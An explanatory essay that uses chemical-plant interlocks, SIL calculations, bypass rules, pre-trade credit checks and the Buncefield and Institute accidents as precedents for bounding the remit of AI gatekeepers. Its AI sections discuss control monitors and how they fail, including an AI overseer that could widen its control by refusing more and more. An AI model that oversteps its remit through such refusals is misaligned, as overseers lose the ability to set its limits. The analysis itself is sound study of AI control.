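# Industrial safety interlocks and pre-trade risk checks as precedents for AI gatekeepers with a bounded remit

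## What a safety gate is and what it means for its remit to stay bounded

A safety gate is a mechanism that an action must pass before taking effect, or that stops a process at a set limit. Chemical plants have gates that close valves and stop pumps. Stockbrokers in the United States have gates that block certain orders before they reach an exchange. Researchers now propose gates for artificial intelligence, in which one AI system checks what another is about to do.

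A gate's remit defines what the gate covers, on what grounds it may intervene, what it may do, and who sets or overrides its limits. The remit stays bounded when people outside the gate set these terms in advance and the gate follows them until someone with the authority to change them does so openly.

### Two small gates

A petrol storage tank filled by pipeline can have a level switch near the top. When the petrol reaches the switch, a circuit closes a valve in the filling line, whether or not anyone in the control room is watching. Engineers call such an automatic link an interlock. *Don't Underestimate Overfilling's Risks*, an article in the trade magazine Chemical Processing, describes this tank arrangement and stresses that the sensor and valve should be independent. The sensor, logic and valve together make up a safety instrumented system (SIS), which plants keep separate from the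 tank's everyday controls. Closing this valve at this level is one safety function. The first edition of the process-industry standard IEC 61511, *Functional Safety* (IEC, 2003), ties every safety function to "a specific hazardous event", which here is an overflow. It also grades how reliable a function must be, using four safety integrity levels.

A broker might allow a customer $10 million of credit. If the customer has used $9.8 million and sends an order to buy $500,000 of shares, the broker's software adds the two figures, finds the total above the limit and refuses the order, which never reaches the exchange. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires checks of this kind under its Market Access Rule. According to the Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), the credit thresholds must be "pre-set", so the limit exists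 before the order arrives. FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, also stresses in its summary, *Market Access*, that the broker must apply the controls before the trade.

An alarm is weaker than a gate. In *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, treats an alarm as a function that works only if an operator responds, and credits a basic alarm with reducing risk by a factor of ten at most. Surveillance software that reviews trades afterwards is not a gate either. In *TradeGauntlet*, a simulator for testing controls on AI trading agents, Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) call such software a detector, which raises an alert about orders that have already gone out.

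### What an AI gatekeeper is

An AI gatekeeper checks the actions or outputs of another AI system and lets through only those that meet a stated safety requirement. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, has a programme to develop one. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) describes a gatekeeper that keeps other AI agents within agreed guardrails "for a given application", such as balancing an electricity grid.

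Older gates attract attention partly because people trust them. ARIA wants guarantees for AI like those the public expects from nuclear power and passenger aviation. Two 2026 papers apply conventional gates to AI systems. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* treats existing market-access controls as a ready-made principle for AI systems with authority to place orders. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* recommends treating an agent that runs an instrument as a fallible operator and keeping the instrument's interlocks in place.

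A gate's remit is harder to keep bounded when the gate is itself an AI system. A level switch responds only to level, but a system able to assess another AI's plans could assess almost anything about them, so a gatekeeper built to block one kind of action might come to decide far more than its builders intended. Some proposals are broad from the start. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) gives, as an example of a safety specification, the requirement that an AI system never take an action that may plausibly cause harm to a human. This would require formal definitions of harm and causation. *Law Informs Code* (2022) quotes Etzioni and Etzioni's idea of "AI Guardians", which would interrogate, supervise and audit other AI programs and keep their decisions within the law.

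The reach of a gatekeeper also depends on how many systems have to pass through it. ARIA's programme aimed to build consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers. In May 2026 its director, Ammann, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on this had become less likely. Reliability is also a concern. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that AI monitors are open to the same risks as the agents they watch, and that a monitor's failure would do more damage the more people relied on it.

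### Six questions about any gate

Six questions pin down a gate's remit. The table answers them for the tank and the credit check.

| Question | Tank switch | Credit check |
|---|---|---|
| Which actions pass through the gate? | Filling one tank through one line | Orders the broker sends to a trading venue |
| On what grounds may it intervene? | The liquid has reached a set level | The order would exceed a set credit limit |
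| May it only refuse, or may it also act? | It acts, by closing a valve | It only refuses |
| Who sets its limits? | The company running the site, after a hazard assessment | The broker, after examining the customer's business and finances |
| Who can override it? | Staff whom the site authorises to use a bypass | The broker, by raising the limit |
| What information does it collect? | One level reading | The customer's orders and running total |

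Trading and industrial plants often differ in who sets and overrides the limits. SEC staff leave the dollar figure to the broker's reasonable business judgement but expect the broker to be able to justify it (*Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls*, 2014). Only the broker providing access may adjust a customer's credit limit during the day, so the customer cannot loosen its own check. A broker trading for its own account, however, sets its own limit. A plant is usually in the same position as that broker, because the company that loses production when the valve closes also chooses the trip level and controls the bypass. The IEC leaves the assignment of responsibilities to safety planning and national regulation.

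Whether a gate may take actions of its own matters more for software than for valves. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) describes a gate over an AI agent that can allow an action, block it, or substitute another. Closing a valve is a single action that engineers chose in advance, whereas a substitute could be any action, so a gatekeeper that may substitute freely has started to do the agent's job.

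*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a design in which a learned component, acting as overseer, may narrow an agent's authority or demand further approval where its governing instruments provide for that, but cannot widen the agent's authority without an authorised amendment. It may propose an amendment when the responsible person keeps approving the same class of act. This design guards against a lax overseer but does less against one that refuses more and more, because each narrowing of the agent's authority gives the overseer more control. Protection against that depends on how tightly the instruments limit the narrowing.

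The information a gate needs depends on its grounds for intervening. A level switch needs one measurement. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* requires a world model, a formal description of how the relevant part of the world behaves, that covers all potential future effects relevant to the specification. If the specification is "no plausible harm to anyone", the model would have to cover a great deal.

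### Safe states and false refusals

Both small gates rely on a safe state, a condition the system can be put into to avoid the hazard. For the tank this is a closed valve, and for the broker it is an unsent order, which leaves the customer's exposure unchanged. Neither gate has to work out the best action, because stopping is good enough.

Stopping is not always enough, even in industrial plants. IEC notes that some situations have a safe state only while the process is under continuous control. Blocking a trade order can also be the wrong outcome if the order was meant to reduce a dangerous position. Ray's theory treats blocking as a safe default for an AI agent, because a blocked action adds no violation of a safety rule. Ray deliberately excludes delays, retries and other side effects of the block from this result, but these may be what matters if the agent is halfway through a task that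 someone depends on.

A gate makes a false refusal when it intervenes against something safe. Plant engineers call this a spurious trip, as when the valve closes although the tank is half empty. Ye (2020) lists the consequences in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*. Production stops, and staff must investigate and restart the process, which gives them new chances to make mistakes. Operators who lose trust in the function may also bypass it.

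Extra equipment can make the problem worse. Put two shut-off valves in series and either one can stop a real overflow, which is safer, but either one can also close by mistake. If each valve does so once in ten years, the line stops needlessly about twice in ten years. Voting between sensors works the other way. For an arrangement that trips only when two of three sensors agree, Ye gives the spurious trip rate as

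6(1 − β)²λ² · MDT + βλ

where λ is the rate of false signals from one sensor, MDT is the time a repair takes, and β is the share of failures that strike all the sensors at once. Suppose each sensor gives one false signal in ten years, repairs take a day and β is 5%. The result is about one spurious trip in two centuries, nearly all of it from the shared failures in the second term.

A pre-trade check might wrongly refuse a large order from a customer who can easily pay for it but whose credit limit is out of date. One effective practice listed in FINRA's *Market Access Rule* is for the firm to approve and document a temporary increase, then put the limit back. Tighter gates still block legitimate business. When Nandi and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5.5 act as a market maker in simulated trading, their stricter gate stopped it from trading with itself but also cut its matched buying and selling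 by about 15%.

Ray calls a gate sound if nothing unsafe passes, and transparent if it never blocks or alters anything compliant. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, proves that if a gatekeeper has to judge arbitrary computer programs, no set of machine-checkable rules can clear every safe program without also clearing an unsafe one. For example, a program might search for a counterexample to an unsolved mathematical conjecture and perform a forbidden operation only if it finds one. Certifying that program as safe would require proving the conjecture. Such programs are rare among the random ones Pérez-Acle simulated, but an adversary can write them on purpose.

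Pérez-Acle shows that a gatekeeper can have a checkable list that includes everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse. Programs in between may be allowed or refused. If nobody outside the gate decides how wide that middle range is, the gate's case-by-case decisions will determine it.

### Growth, bypass and gap

A remit grows when a gate covers more actions, intervenes on new grounds, can do more than before, or collects more information. The nearest scholarly term is function creep, which Koops, in *The concept of function creep* (2021), defines as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in what a data-processing system properly does. The word "imperceptibly" distinguishes creep from a change that a regulator or a plant's management makes openly. Open changes can also add up, so it matters both how far a remit has grown and whether anyone decided that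 it should.

Bypass has the opposite effect, because the written remit stays the same but the gate no longer governs what people do once someone has switched it off or held it open. Machine guards are often bypassed. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* (2024), from the German social accident insurers, cites a 2006 study that found over a third of safeguards on metalworking machines were bypassed. An earlier DGUV notice gives the figure as at least 37% of stationary industrial machines, and says people bypass safeguards partly to simplify or speed up work. The figure is an estimate by about 1,000 safety experts, not a count of machines.

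A gap is something the remit never covered. The tank switch does nothing about a leaking pipe. According to the SEC's staff, the Market Access Rule does not apply to futures contracts. A reckless futures order can therefore go out without anyone breaking the rule or bypassing its checks.

After an accident, people tend to say "the safeguard failed" in all of these cases, but the remedies differ. A bypass calls for better enforcement or a gate with fewer false refusals. If the hazard was outside the gate's remit, closing that gap means enlarging the remit, so a series of accidents can expand it for good reasons.

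### One gate, the rulebook and the number of gates

Growth can also happen at different levels. A single gate grows if the broker's credit check starts refusing orders because a customer's trading pattern looks suspicious. A rulebook grows when it is extended to new industries or products. IEC 61511 adapts a general standard, IEC 61508, to process plants, but each tank switch still has the same narrow job. The number of gates grows when a plant adds a pressure trip beside its level trip. Each trip remains narrow, but operators face more automatic stops and more chances of a false one.

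A longer rulebook or a plant with more interlocks does not show that any one gate decides more than it used to. With AI gatekeepers, however, a longer rulebook could widen what a single gate decides. Covering a second hazard in a plant means buying another sensor and another valve, whereas a general-purpose gatekeeper might need only another specification.

### Bounded and effective are separate properties

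A gate can keep to its remit and still fail at it. HSE's *Overfill of vapour recovery units* (2023) describes a petrol vapour recovery unit whose overfill protection had one narrow job but depended on the ordinary control system. When the control system failed, the protection failed with it and the valves stayed open.

A gatekeeper could also have an excellent accident record without a fixed remit, if it blocked every dangerous act but decided for itself each month what else counted as dangerous. Ray notes that a gate can earn a statistical safety certificate by blocking everything. Accident figures would not reveal either problem, so someone has to examine what the gate refused and why.

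## How IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 fix what an interlock may do

IEC 61508, the general standard, and IEC 61511, its version for process plants, both set out a procedure called the safety life cycle, which runs from a study of the hazards to the removal of the equipment. Neither standard lists permitted interlocks. Engineers define each interlock's remit during the life cycle, in a specification they write before designing the equipment.

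IEC replaced the 2003 edition of IEC 61511 in 2016. The second edition keeps the steps in the same order, adds requirements on managing changes and assessing security risks, and revises the rules on backup hardware. IEC 61508 is also in its second edition. *Standards Development*, a page from the industry group The 61508 Association, gives early 2027 as the expected date for the third.

### Hazard analysis and allocation

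A team first describes each hazardous event, its possible causes (including human error), its consequences and its likelihood. The team must also consider start-up, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running. IEC prefers processes that are safe by design, with trips to handle the remaining risk.

The team must record its assumptions, including how often it expects the plant to need each protection and how much it relies on people. Under the IEC's rules, the team may not assume that the ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than 0.00001 times an hour, or about once in eleven years, unless that system itself meets the safety standard. A company therefore cannot justify leaving out a trip by claiming that its controls hardly ever fail.

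The team then divides the necessary risk reduction among several layers of protection, a step called allocation. These layers can include the ordinary controls, alarms that an operator answers, mechanical devices such as relief valves, and the safety instrumented system. One common method, layer of protection analysis, multiplies the frequency of the initial fault by the chance that each independent layer fails. After the Buncefield fuel depot explosion of 2005, investigators asked the industry to agree on common methods for this work, and the regulator, HSE, examined companies' results in *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*.

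A team can credit the layers outside the safety instrumented system with only limited risk reduction. Under the 2003 edition of IEC 61511, an ordinary control system must be credited with a risk reduction factor of less than ten. HSE treats an alarm credited with a factor of more than ten as a safety instrumented system, which brings it under IEC 61511. If the risk is still above the tolerable level after the other layers are counted, the team assigns the remaining reduction to a trip.

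The size of the gap determines the trip's safety integrity level (SIL). For a rarely needed trip, the SIL is a range for its average probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that the trip does not work when needed.

| SIL | Average PFD | Factor by which the trip reduces risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
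| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

A trip with a PFD of 0.005, for example, fails once in every 200 times the plant needs it. Functions that work continuously have a separate scale, in dangerous failures per hour.

SIL 4 is rare in process plants. Under the 2003 edition of IEC 61511, engineers whose analysis calls for SIL 4 should consider changing the process or adding other layers of protection, because that performance is hard to achieve and maintain. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the draft third edition of IEC 61508, does not allow anyone to claim a failure measure below the lower limit of the SIL 4 band for a single system.

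Neither standard states which SIL a particular hazard needs. That depends on how much risk is tolerable, which is a matter for the company and national law. Two sites with the same tank could properly require different SILs.

### The written requirement

The safety requirements specification is the step that limits the remit. In a simple case it names one measurement, one limit, one action and one safe state. For the petrol tank, it might require the inlet valve to close within 60 seconds of the level reaching 9.5 metres, with a shut filling line as the safe state.

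The specification also covers the SIL, the interval between tests, how staff reset the system after a trip, and how they may bypass it. The time allowed for the action depends on the process. Kenexis, a safety consultancy, quotes the current rule that a function must reach the safe state "within the process safety time", which means before the fault can cause the hazardous event. If petrol would reach the rim four minutes after passing the switch, the valve has to shut in less than four minutes.

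IEC allows a function to combine several readings through logic or a mathematical formula, but the formula must be in the specification. The designers must then build what the specification describes. To make the trip also respond to an odd vibration in the pump, they have to go back to the hazard analysis and establish which hazardous event the vibration indicates, a limit for it and a share of the risk reduction.

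Narrow functions can still create a hazard together. Several units might each vent gas to a flare safely, but overload it if they all vent at once. The IEC requires the specification to identify such cases. Each trip responds only to its own measurement and can't detect the overload, so the people writing the specification have to consider the whole plant.

### Design and separation

Suppose the tank's gauge sticks at a low reading. The control system keeps filling the tank, and a trip that reads the same gauge does not activate, so a single fault both creates the danger and disables the protection against it.

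For this reason IEC requires the safety instrumented system to be independent of the ordinary controls, unless the controls meet the safety standard. When the failure of a sensor or valve would create a need for the trip, the two systems may share that device only if an analysis shows the overall risk is acceptable. In the vapour recovery unit that HSE investigated, the overfill protection, over-temperature protection and emergency shutdown all relied on the control system, so the unit lost all three, and liquid ran out of its air outlet stack.

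Separation also makes the interlock's remit harder to change. Under the 2003 edition of IEC 61511, operators must not be able to change the trip's software from their own screens. Engineers make changes through a separate interface with access controls. Sensors with adjustable settings need protection against accidental remote changes, unless a safety review allows otherwise.

The same edition restricts the software. It covers programs in fixed or limited languages, such as ladder logic, which represents a program as a diagram of electrical contacts. Developers who use a general programming language must follow IEC 61508 instead. If a company wants to use an ordinary industrial controller for a SIL 2 function because the controller has performed well elsewhere, a formal assessment must show, among other things, that the system uses neither artificial intelligence nor "dynamic reconfiguration".

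After a trip, the system normally holds the plant in its safe state until a person resets it. Staff can normally also stop the plant themselves with a manual control, such as a push button, that works without the trip's logic.

### Validation and proof testing

Validation compares the installed system with its specification before the hazard is present. The team checks start-up, shutdown, resets, bypasses, impossible sensor readings and loss of power. It must also show that the software does nothing outside its specification that endangers safety, so a feature nobody asked for warrants investigation even if it works. Before dangerous material enters the plant, staff return every bypass to its normal position.

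A trip rarely has to act, so it can be broken for months without anyone noticing. Periodic proof tests check for these hidden faults. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* explains that the chance of a hidden fault rises until a test reveals the fault and someone repairs it. The IEC requires tests of the whole chain, from the sensor through the logic to the valve.

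Manufacturers often recommend a test interval, such as a year, but *How to decide the proof test frequency?*, by the consultancy Risknowlogy, points out that under the standards the interval should come from the PFD calculation. Regulators check this, and HSE's *Discipline guidance* expects hazardous sites to explain how they derived the interval and justify any departure from the standards.

Tests do not find every fault. HSE's examples include canisters of explosion-suppressing powder, which a test would destroy, and equipment that staff cannot test in the usual way while the plant is running. A calculation that assumes perfect tests will overstate the trip's reliability.

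### An illustrative calculation

The following figures are invented and cover only the level switch. A real calculation for the whole safety function would add the failure probabilities of the logic and the valve.

The tank's gauge fails 0.1 times a year, slightly more often than the best figure IEC allows anyone to assume for an ordinary control system. An independent alarm then warns the operator, who misses it one time in ten. Without a trip, the tank would overflow 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 times a year, or once a century. The company can tolerate 0.00005 overflows a year, so the trip needs

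PFD = 0.00005 / 0.01 = 0.005

which is in the SIL 2 band.

For a single device that the plant seldom needs, HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* gives the average PFD as

PFD = λT / 2

where λ is the rate of dangerous failures and T is the time between tests. The division by two is there because a hidden fault can begin at any point between tests, so on average it has been present for half the interval. The formula assumes quick repairs, no more than one demand a year, and no more than two demands for every test.

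Suppose the switch has 0.000002 dangerous undetected failures an hour. A year has 8,760 hours, so yearly tests give a PFD of 0.0088, which is too high. Half-yearly tests give 0.0044, which is low enough.

Both results are within the SIL 2 band. A company that had written only "SIL 2" in its specification could test the switch once a year, stay within the band, and still expect overflows at nearly twice the rate it had called tolerable. The IEC accepts either a band or a specific figure as the target, depending on how the company did its analysis. A specific figure is safer when the requirement is near the strict end of the band.

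If the alarm reads the same faulty gauge, it stays silent when the gauge sticks, and nothing prompts the operator to act. The alarm then gets no credit, so the trip has to handle 0.1 demands a year and its target falls to 0.00005 / 0.1 = 0.0005, which is SIL 3. Sharing the gauge makes the requirement ten times stricter, even though the tank, the switch and the tolerable risk are unchanged. To meet it with one switch, staff would have to test the switch about every three weeks.

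### Two switches and their shared failures

The company could instead fit two switches, either of which can close the valve. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) gives the standard's formula for such a pair. If the switches have no self-diagnosis and repairs are quick, it reduces to

PFD = ((1 − β)λT)² / 3 + βλT / 2

where β is again the share of failures that strike both switches together. The first term is the chance that both have failed separately, and the second is the chance that one cause has disabled both. A batch of badly made switches or a sticky deposit could do this, as could a technician who makes the same mistake on each.

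With half-yearly tests and β at 10%, the first term is about 0.00002 and the second about 0.00044. The total is 0.00046, just inside the target, and shared failures account for about 95% of it. If the switches were completely independent, the PFD would be about 0.000026, which is low enough for SIL 4.

A third identical switch would hardly help, because whatever disables the first two would probably disable the third. A switch that works on a different principle would help more, and so would testing more often. The IEC asks engineers to consider independence, diversity and physical distance when they assess failures that affect several switches at once.

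The result is also sensitive to β, which engineers have to estimate. If β were 12% instead of 10%, the PFD would rise to about 0.00055 and miss the target.

The 2003 edition of IEC 61511 also sets a minimum amount of backup, partly because such calculations involve so many assumptions. Sensors for a SIL 2 function must be able to survive one dangerous fault, and those for SIL 3 must survive two. Engineers can reduce each figure by one if the device has a proven record and its settings are limited and protected. The single switch at SIL 2 and the pair at SIL 3 would both depend on that reduction.

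### Bypass

Staff sometimes need to switch a trip off, for instance to test it without stopping the plant. The 2016 edition of IEC 61511 defines a bypass as any action or facility that prevents all or part of the safety system from working. Its examples include blocking a sensor's signal from the trip logic while the operator still sees the reading, and a pipe that carries the flow around a shut-off valve.

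Under the 2003 edition, designers must minimise the need for bypasses while the plant is running. The main rules for the bypasses that remain are:

- a key lock or password protects each bypass switch;
- an alarm or a procedure alerts the operator that part of the system is out of action;
- bypasses should leave alarms and manual shutdown working;
- the specification states how staff will clear the bypass;
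- the operating procedures set out any extra precautions needed in the meantime.

A detected fault raises much the same problem, because the trip is no longer protecting the plant. According to Kenexis, the company can either shut down or keep running under temporary measures while it repairs the fault. Where a function depends on a single device, IEC's 2003 text allows the second option only if the temporary measures reduce risk at least as much as the working system did, and it requires the plant to go to a safe state if the repair takes longer than the design assumed.

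In the tank example, the trip reduces risk by a factor of 200. A basic alarm can be credited with a factor of ten at most, so asking someone to watch the level more closely would not adequately replace the trip. Without the trip, the company would have to find a much stronger safeguard than an alarm or stop filling the tank.

These rules make a bypass a planned part of the interlock's remit, with a set start and end and a known loss of safety. They depend on people following them, because a lock that keeps out staff without a key can't stop a keyholder from leaving the bypass on.

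### Changes and decommissioning

IEC requires anyone modifying a safety instrumented system to first analyse the effect on safety and obtain authorisation. If the change affects safety, the work returns to the earliest step of the life cycle that the change affects. Raising the tank's trip point from 9.5 to 9.7 metres would reopen at least the written requirement, because it would leave less time to close the valve. Adding a new reason to trip would reopen the hazard analysis.

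The company must keep a record of the reason for the change, the hazards affected, the approvals and the tests. A change to the trip's program normally requires a full proof test. Staff also inspect the equipment periodically for unauthorised modifications.

A trip can become inadequate even if nobody changes it. Faster filling pumps, for example, would leave less time between the liquid reaching the switch and reaching the rim. IEC therefore asks companies to also review changes to the process and its ordinary controls, in case they affect how often the plant needs the trip or how well the trip works.

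Removing a trip takes similar effort. The company has to update the hazard assessment, consider the effect on neighbouring units and obtain authorisation before it starts. As a result, an obsolete trip may stay in place for a while, but nobody can properly remove one just because it is a nuisance.

A remit can still grow under change control, but each extension becomes an open decision, recorded with a reason and a name. Change control is a weaker check on the company's own judgement. Because IEC does not assign responsibilities, a company might authorise its own changes, and a regulator might look at the records later or not at all.

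### What false trips cost

In the first version of the tank example, the plant needs the trip only when the gauge and the operator both fail, which happens about once a century. If the switch also gives a false signal once in ten years, it will stop the filling without cause ten times for every overflow it prevents. If each false stop costs £50,000 in delayed deliveries and restart work, false trips cost an average of £5,000 a year. Adding a second switch that can close the valve by itself doubles that cost.

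Making a trip safer can also make it stop the plant more often. For example, a valve that closes when the power fails protects the tank, but every power cut then interrupts filling. Voting among three sensors reduces trips caused by false signals, but the company has to buy and test all three.

The specification must state the highest rate of false trips that the company will accept. This limits how often the trip may act needlessly, while the SIL limits how often it may fail to act. Once the system is running, the company must also investigate the causes of false trips. IEC notes a principle accepted in many countries, that companies should keep adding protection until the cost becomes disproportionate to the risk reduction. The expected cost of false trips counts toward that cost.

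A company that adds a trip loses money when that trip stops production needlessly, so it has a reason to ask whether the hazard justifies it. This limits the number of trips without a rule against having too many. The same incentive may tempt a company to leave out a useful trip or bypass an existing one. Neighbours and workers would bear much of the harm from an explosion, while the company keeps the savings from having fewer trips, so regulators have to press companies to install useful trips and keep them in service.

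### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a software safety engineer at MIT, objects to assigning failure probabilities to software and design errors. Engineers can work out a failure rate for switches, which wear out and corrode, by counting failures across thousands of them. Software does not wear out, but if its instructions are wrong for a certain situation, it will go wrong whenever that situation arises, however reliable the computer is. Leveson also argues that accidents can happen even when every component works as designed, because the designers misunderstood the process or overlooked how its parts would interact.

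Suppose the company installs the faster pumps and nobody reviews the trip. The switch would work and the valve would close within its specified 60 seconds, but petrol would still run over the rim. Half-yearly tests would not reveal the problem, because they check the trip against a specification that is now wrong. The PFD of 0.0044 would still be correct for the switch, but it would be no use for judging the risk of an overflow.

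IEC accepts much of this. It calls such errors systematic failures, and the draft third edition of IEC 61508 states that their probability "cannot in general be quantified". IEC therefore regulates how people develop the system. Developers must follow set practices for specifying, designing, checking and testing it, and the draft of the standard's second part grades many of these techniques by SIL, according to its scope section. Developers who meet all the requirements may claim that the function achieves its target failure figure.

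To reach the final figure, engineers calculate the effect of random hardware failures, then assume that a careful development process has kept design errors from making the result much worse. The IEC bases this assumption on industry's experience and judgement. That may be sensible, but it does not measure how many design errors remain.

The gap is most obvious in software. The 2003 edition of IEC 61511 sets the same requirements for SIL 1, 2 and 3 application programs written in limited languages, although the permitted failure probabilities differ by up to a factor of a thousand. A SIL 3 label is therefore no reason to think that a program contains fewer mistakes than one written to the same rules for SIL 1. Leveson seems right about what the number means, but the development rules are still worth having, because careful specification, independent checks and control of changes are the parts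 of the standard that could catch the pump problem.

IEC's answer is more convincing for simple gates. Only a few kinds of situation can arise for a switch wired to one valve, and engineers can examine most of them. The draft of IEC 61508 allows exemptions from some requirements for low-complexity systems with dependable field experience, and notes that simple designs may be able to do better than the failure limits it sets for more complex ones.

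## Buncefield 2005 and Institute 2008: interlocks that were not in force

Tank 912 at the Buncefield fuel depot in Hertfordshire, England, had the simplest kind of gate, a level switch meant to close the filling valves. On 11 December 2005 the switch did not respond, and the tank overflowed. On 28 August 2008 a waste vessel exploded at a pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, after staff bypassed the interlocks meant to prevent such an explosion.

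### The overflow at Tank 912

The times below come from *Buncefield*, which the COMAH Competent Authority published after the criminal trials ended. HSE and the Environment Agency act together as this authority, which enforces the major-hazard regulations in England and Wales.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:50, 10 December | Petrol starts to flow into Tank 912 from a pipeline |
| 03:05, 11 December | The gauge sticks, so the level on the control room screen stops rising while the tank keeps filling |
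| 05:37 | Petrol starts to spill from vents in the tank roof |
| 06:01 | Someone presses the fire alarm, which starts a water pump, and the vapour explodes almost immediately |

The gauge's three high-level alarms all relied on the stuck reading. Supervisors were used to waiting for the alarms before they acted, so for two and a half hours the tank depended on the separate high-level switch.

More than 250,000 litres of petrol escaped before the explosion. The vapour cloud grew to about 360 metres across and reached neighbouring sites. A spark from the water pump probably ignited it. The explosion injured more than 40 people but killed nobody, partly because the industrial estate next door was quiet early on a Sunday. The fire engulfed more than 20 tanks and burned for five days. Fuel and firefighting chemicals leaked through the walls around the tanks and into the groundwater.

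The supervisors had few other ways to notice the danger or stop the flow. They did not control the pipeline and could not see its flow rate. Nobody told them when the rate rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour shortly before the explosion. Their screen showed an emergency stop button, but nobody had ever connected it. Apart from the level switch, the only ways to shut the pipeline in an emergency were to telephone another terminal or to use a call point on the site next door.

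### A switch that a test could disable

The switch had a weight hanging inside the tank. If the petrol rose too far, the deck floating on it would lift the weight, which would raise a magnet and trigger the shutdown.

Staff could test the switch without filling the tank to a dangerous level by raising a lever, which moved the magnet as the floating deck would have. In normal use the lever was horizontal. It could also drop to a lower position, which was useful only on tanks where the switch guarded against too little liquid. On Tank 912 that position disabled the switch. A padlock was supposed to hold the lever horizontal. Without one, the lever could fall or someone could leave it down.

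A technician could therefore raise the lever, see the alarm work, let go and leave the tank unprotected. The switch would pass the next test too, because raising the lever would bring the magnet back up. Testing more often would not have helped, because the usual PFD calculation holds only if a switch still works after passing its test.

Three companies might have caught the problem. TAV Engineering, which designed and supplied the switch, did not tell its customers that the padlock had become more important after a design change. Motherwell Control Systems, which ordered the switch and installed it on 1 July 2004, apparently thought the padlock was there to deter tampering, and left it off. The depot's operator did not find out how the switch worked. Its safety report required a formal review before anyone replaced critical equipment, but nobody considered one for this switch.

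After the accident, TAV added a pin that stops the lever from dropping below horizontal. The pin protects the tank even if the installer and site staff know nothing about the lever.

### Living with an unreliable gauge

The gauge had stuck 14 times since the tank returned to service on 31 August 2005, or about fifty times a year. IEC 61511 lets engineers assume a dangerous failure rate for ordinary controls as low as about one in eleven years, which would have been far too optimistic for this gauge.

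Supervisors often freed the gauge by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle. At other times they called Motherwell, whose staff never found out why it stuck. The COMAH Competent Authority found that none of the 14 incidents was in the depot's defect log, and that the operations manager did not know how often the gauge failed. Each quick repair put the tank back into use, which removed the immediate reason to report a fault.

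The staff knew they could not trust the system. They sometimes used a small alarm clock as an extra reminder that a tank was nearly full, and one supervisor asked for a second high-level switch. They were also short of time and storage space. The depot was handling four times as much fuel as in its early days, and supervisors worked 12-hour shifts, up to 84 hours a week. When space was tight, they sometimes deliberately let the level rise past the upper alarms.

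The gauge and the switch were supposed to be independent layers of protection. But the depot needed the switch more as the gauge got worse, and managers did not look at the two problems together. A layer of protection analysis is reassuring only if someone keeps checking its probabilities against what is happening on site.

Five companies faced criminal charges. The court fined Total, which ran the depot day to day, £2.6 million for safety and pollution offences, and fined Motherwell £1,000. The judge blamed the failings more on slackness and complacency than on cost cutting.

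### The interlocks at Institute

Bayer CropScience's plant at Institute made methomyl, an insecticide. Some methomyl remained in the waste solvent, and the plant destroyed it in a heated vessel called the residue treater before burning the solvent as fuel. Methomyl gives off heat as it breaks down. In hot solvent it breaks down about as fast as it arrives, but if the vessel is too cold it builds up, and a large amount can then react at once.

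The US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but does not issue fines, examined the explosion. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011) describes three interlocks that kept the vessel's feed valve shut unless:

- the contents were hot enough, with a normal operating temperature of about 135 °C;
- the pressure was below its limit;
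- liquid was circulating through the vessel, which mixed the methomyl into the hot solvent.

Operators needed a password to bypass the temperature and pressure interlocks. The written procedure also required them to partly fill the vessel with clean solvent, heat it and test a sample before adding any methomyl.

None of the three interlocks measured how much methomyl was in the incoming waste. The procedure did not require staff to test the waste, and the pipework had no sampling point. The interlocks would still have guarded against much of the danger by keeping the waste out of a cold vessel.

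### Why operators bypassed the interlocks

The engineers had first set the vessel's minimum temperature at 85 °C. When this proved too low to destroy the methomyl, they raised it to 135 °C and added a heater. More than one operator told investigators that the heater could reach only about 130 °C, so the interlock could block a start-up even when the operators had followed the procedure.

Some operators got round this by bypassing the temperature interlock and opening the valve by hand when the solvent was within five to ten degrees of the operating temperature. Heat from the first methomyl then finished warming the vessel. This had worked before, when the vessel already held hot solvent, and the operators came to see it as a normal part of start-up. The password did little to stop them, because supervisors commonly stayed logged in during start-ups so that operators could bypass troublesome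 safety systems.

The operators wanted an allowance of a few degrees, but the bypass removed the temperature limit. With the interlock off, the valve would open at 60 °C as well as at 130 °C. The plant could have repaired the heater, or its engineers could have worked out whether 130 °C was safe and changed the limit. Either would have dealt with the operators' complaint and kept the interlock working.

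It is unclear how far up the company people knew about the practice. The investigation report says that management was too remote from the unit to know that operators were bypassing critical interlocks. In the news release *CSB Issues Report on 2008 Bayer CropScience Explosion* (2011), the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's investigations manager says that earlier bypasses took place with managers' knowledge. The two statements may refer to different levels of management.

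Another bypass during the same start-up shows how hard it can be to tell a false trip from a real one. Centrifuges upstream of the vessel separated methomyl crystals from solvent, and a high-level trip kept stopping them. A faulty relay in the new control system also stopped the centrifuges when operators tried to run both, and the operators thought the two problems were connected. They bypassed the trip and ran the centrifuges by hand. The trip was responding to a real fault, because the methomyl had not crystallised and the centrifuges were filling with liquid. The dissolved methomyl then flowed towards the residue treater.

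### The explosion

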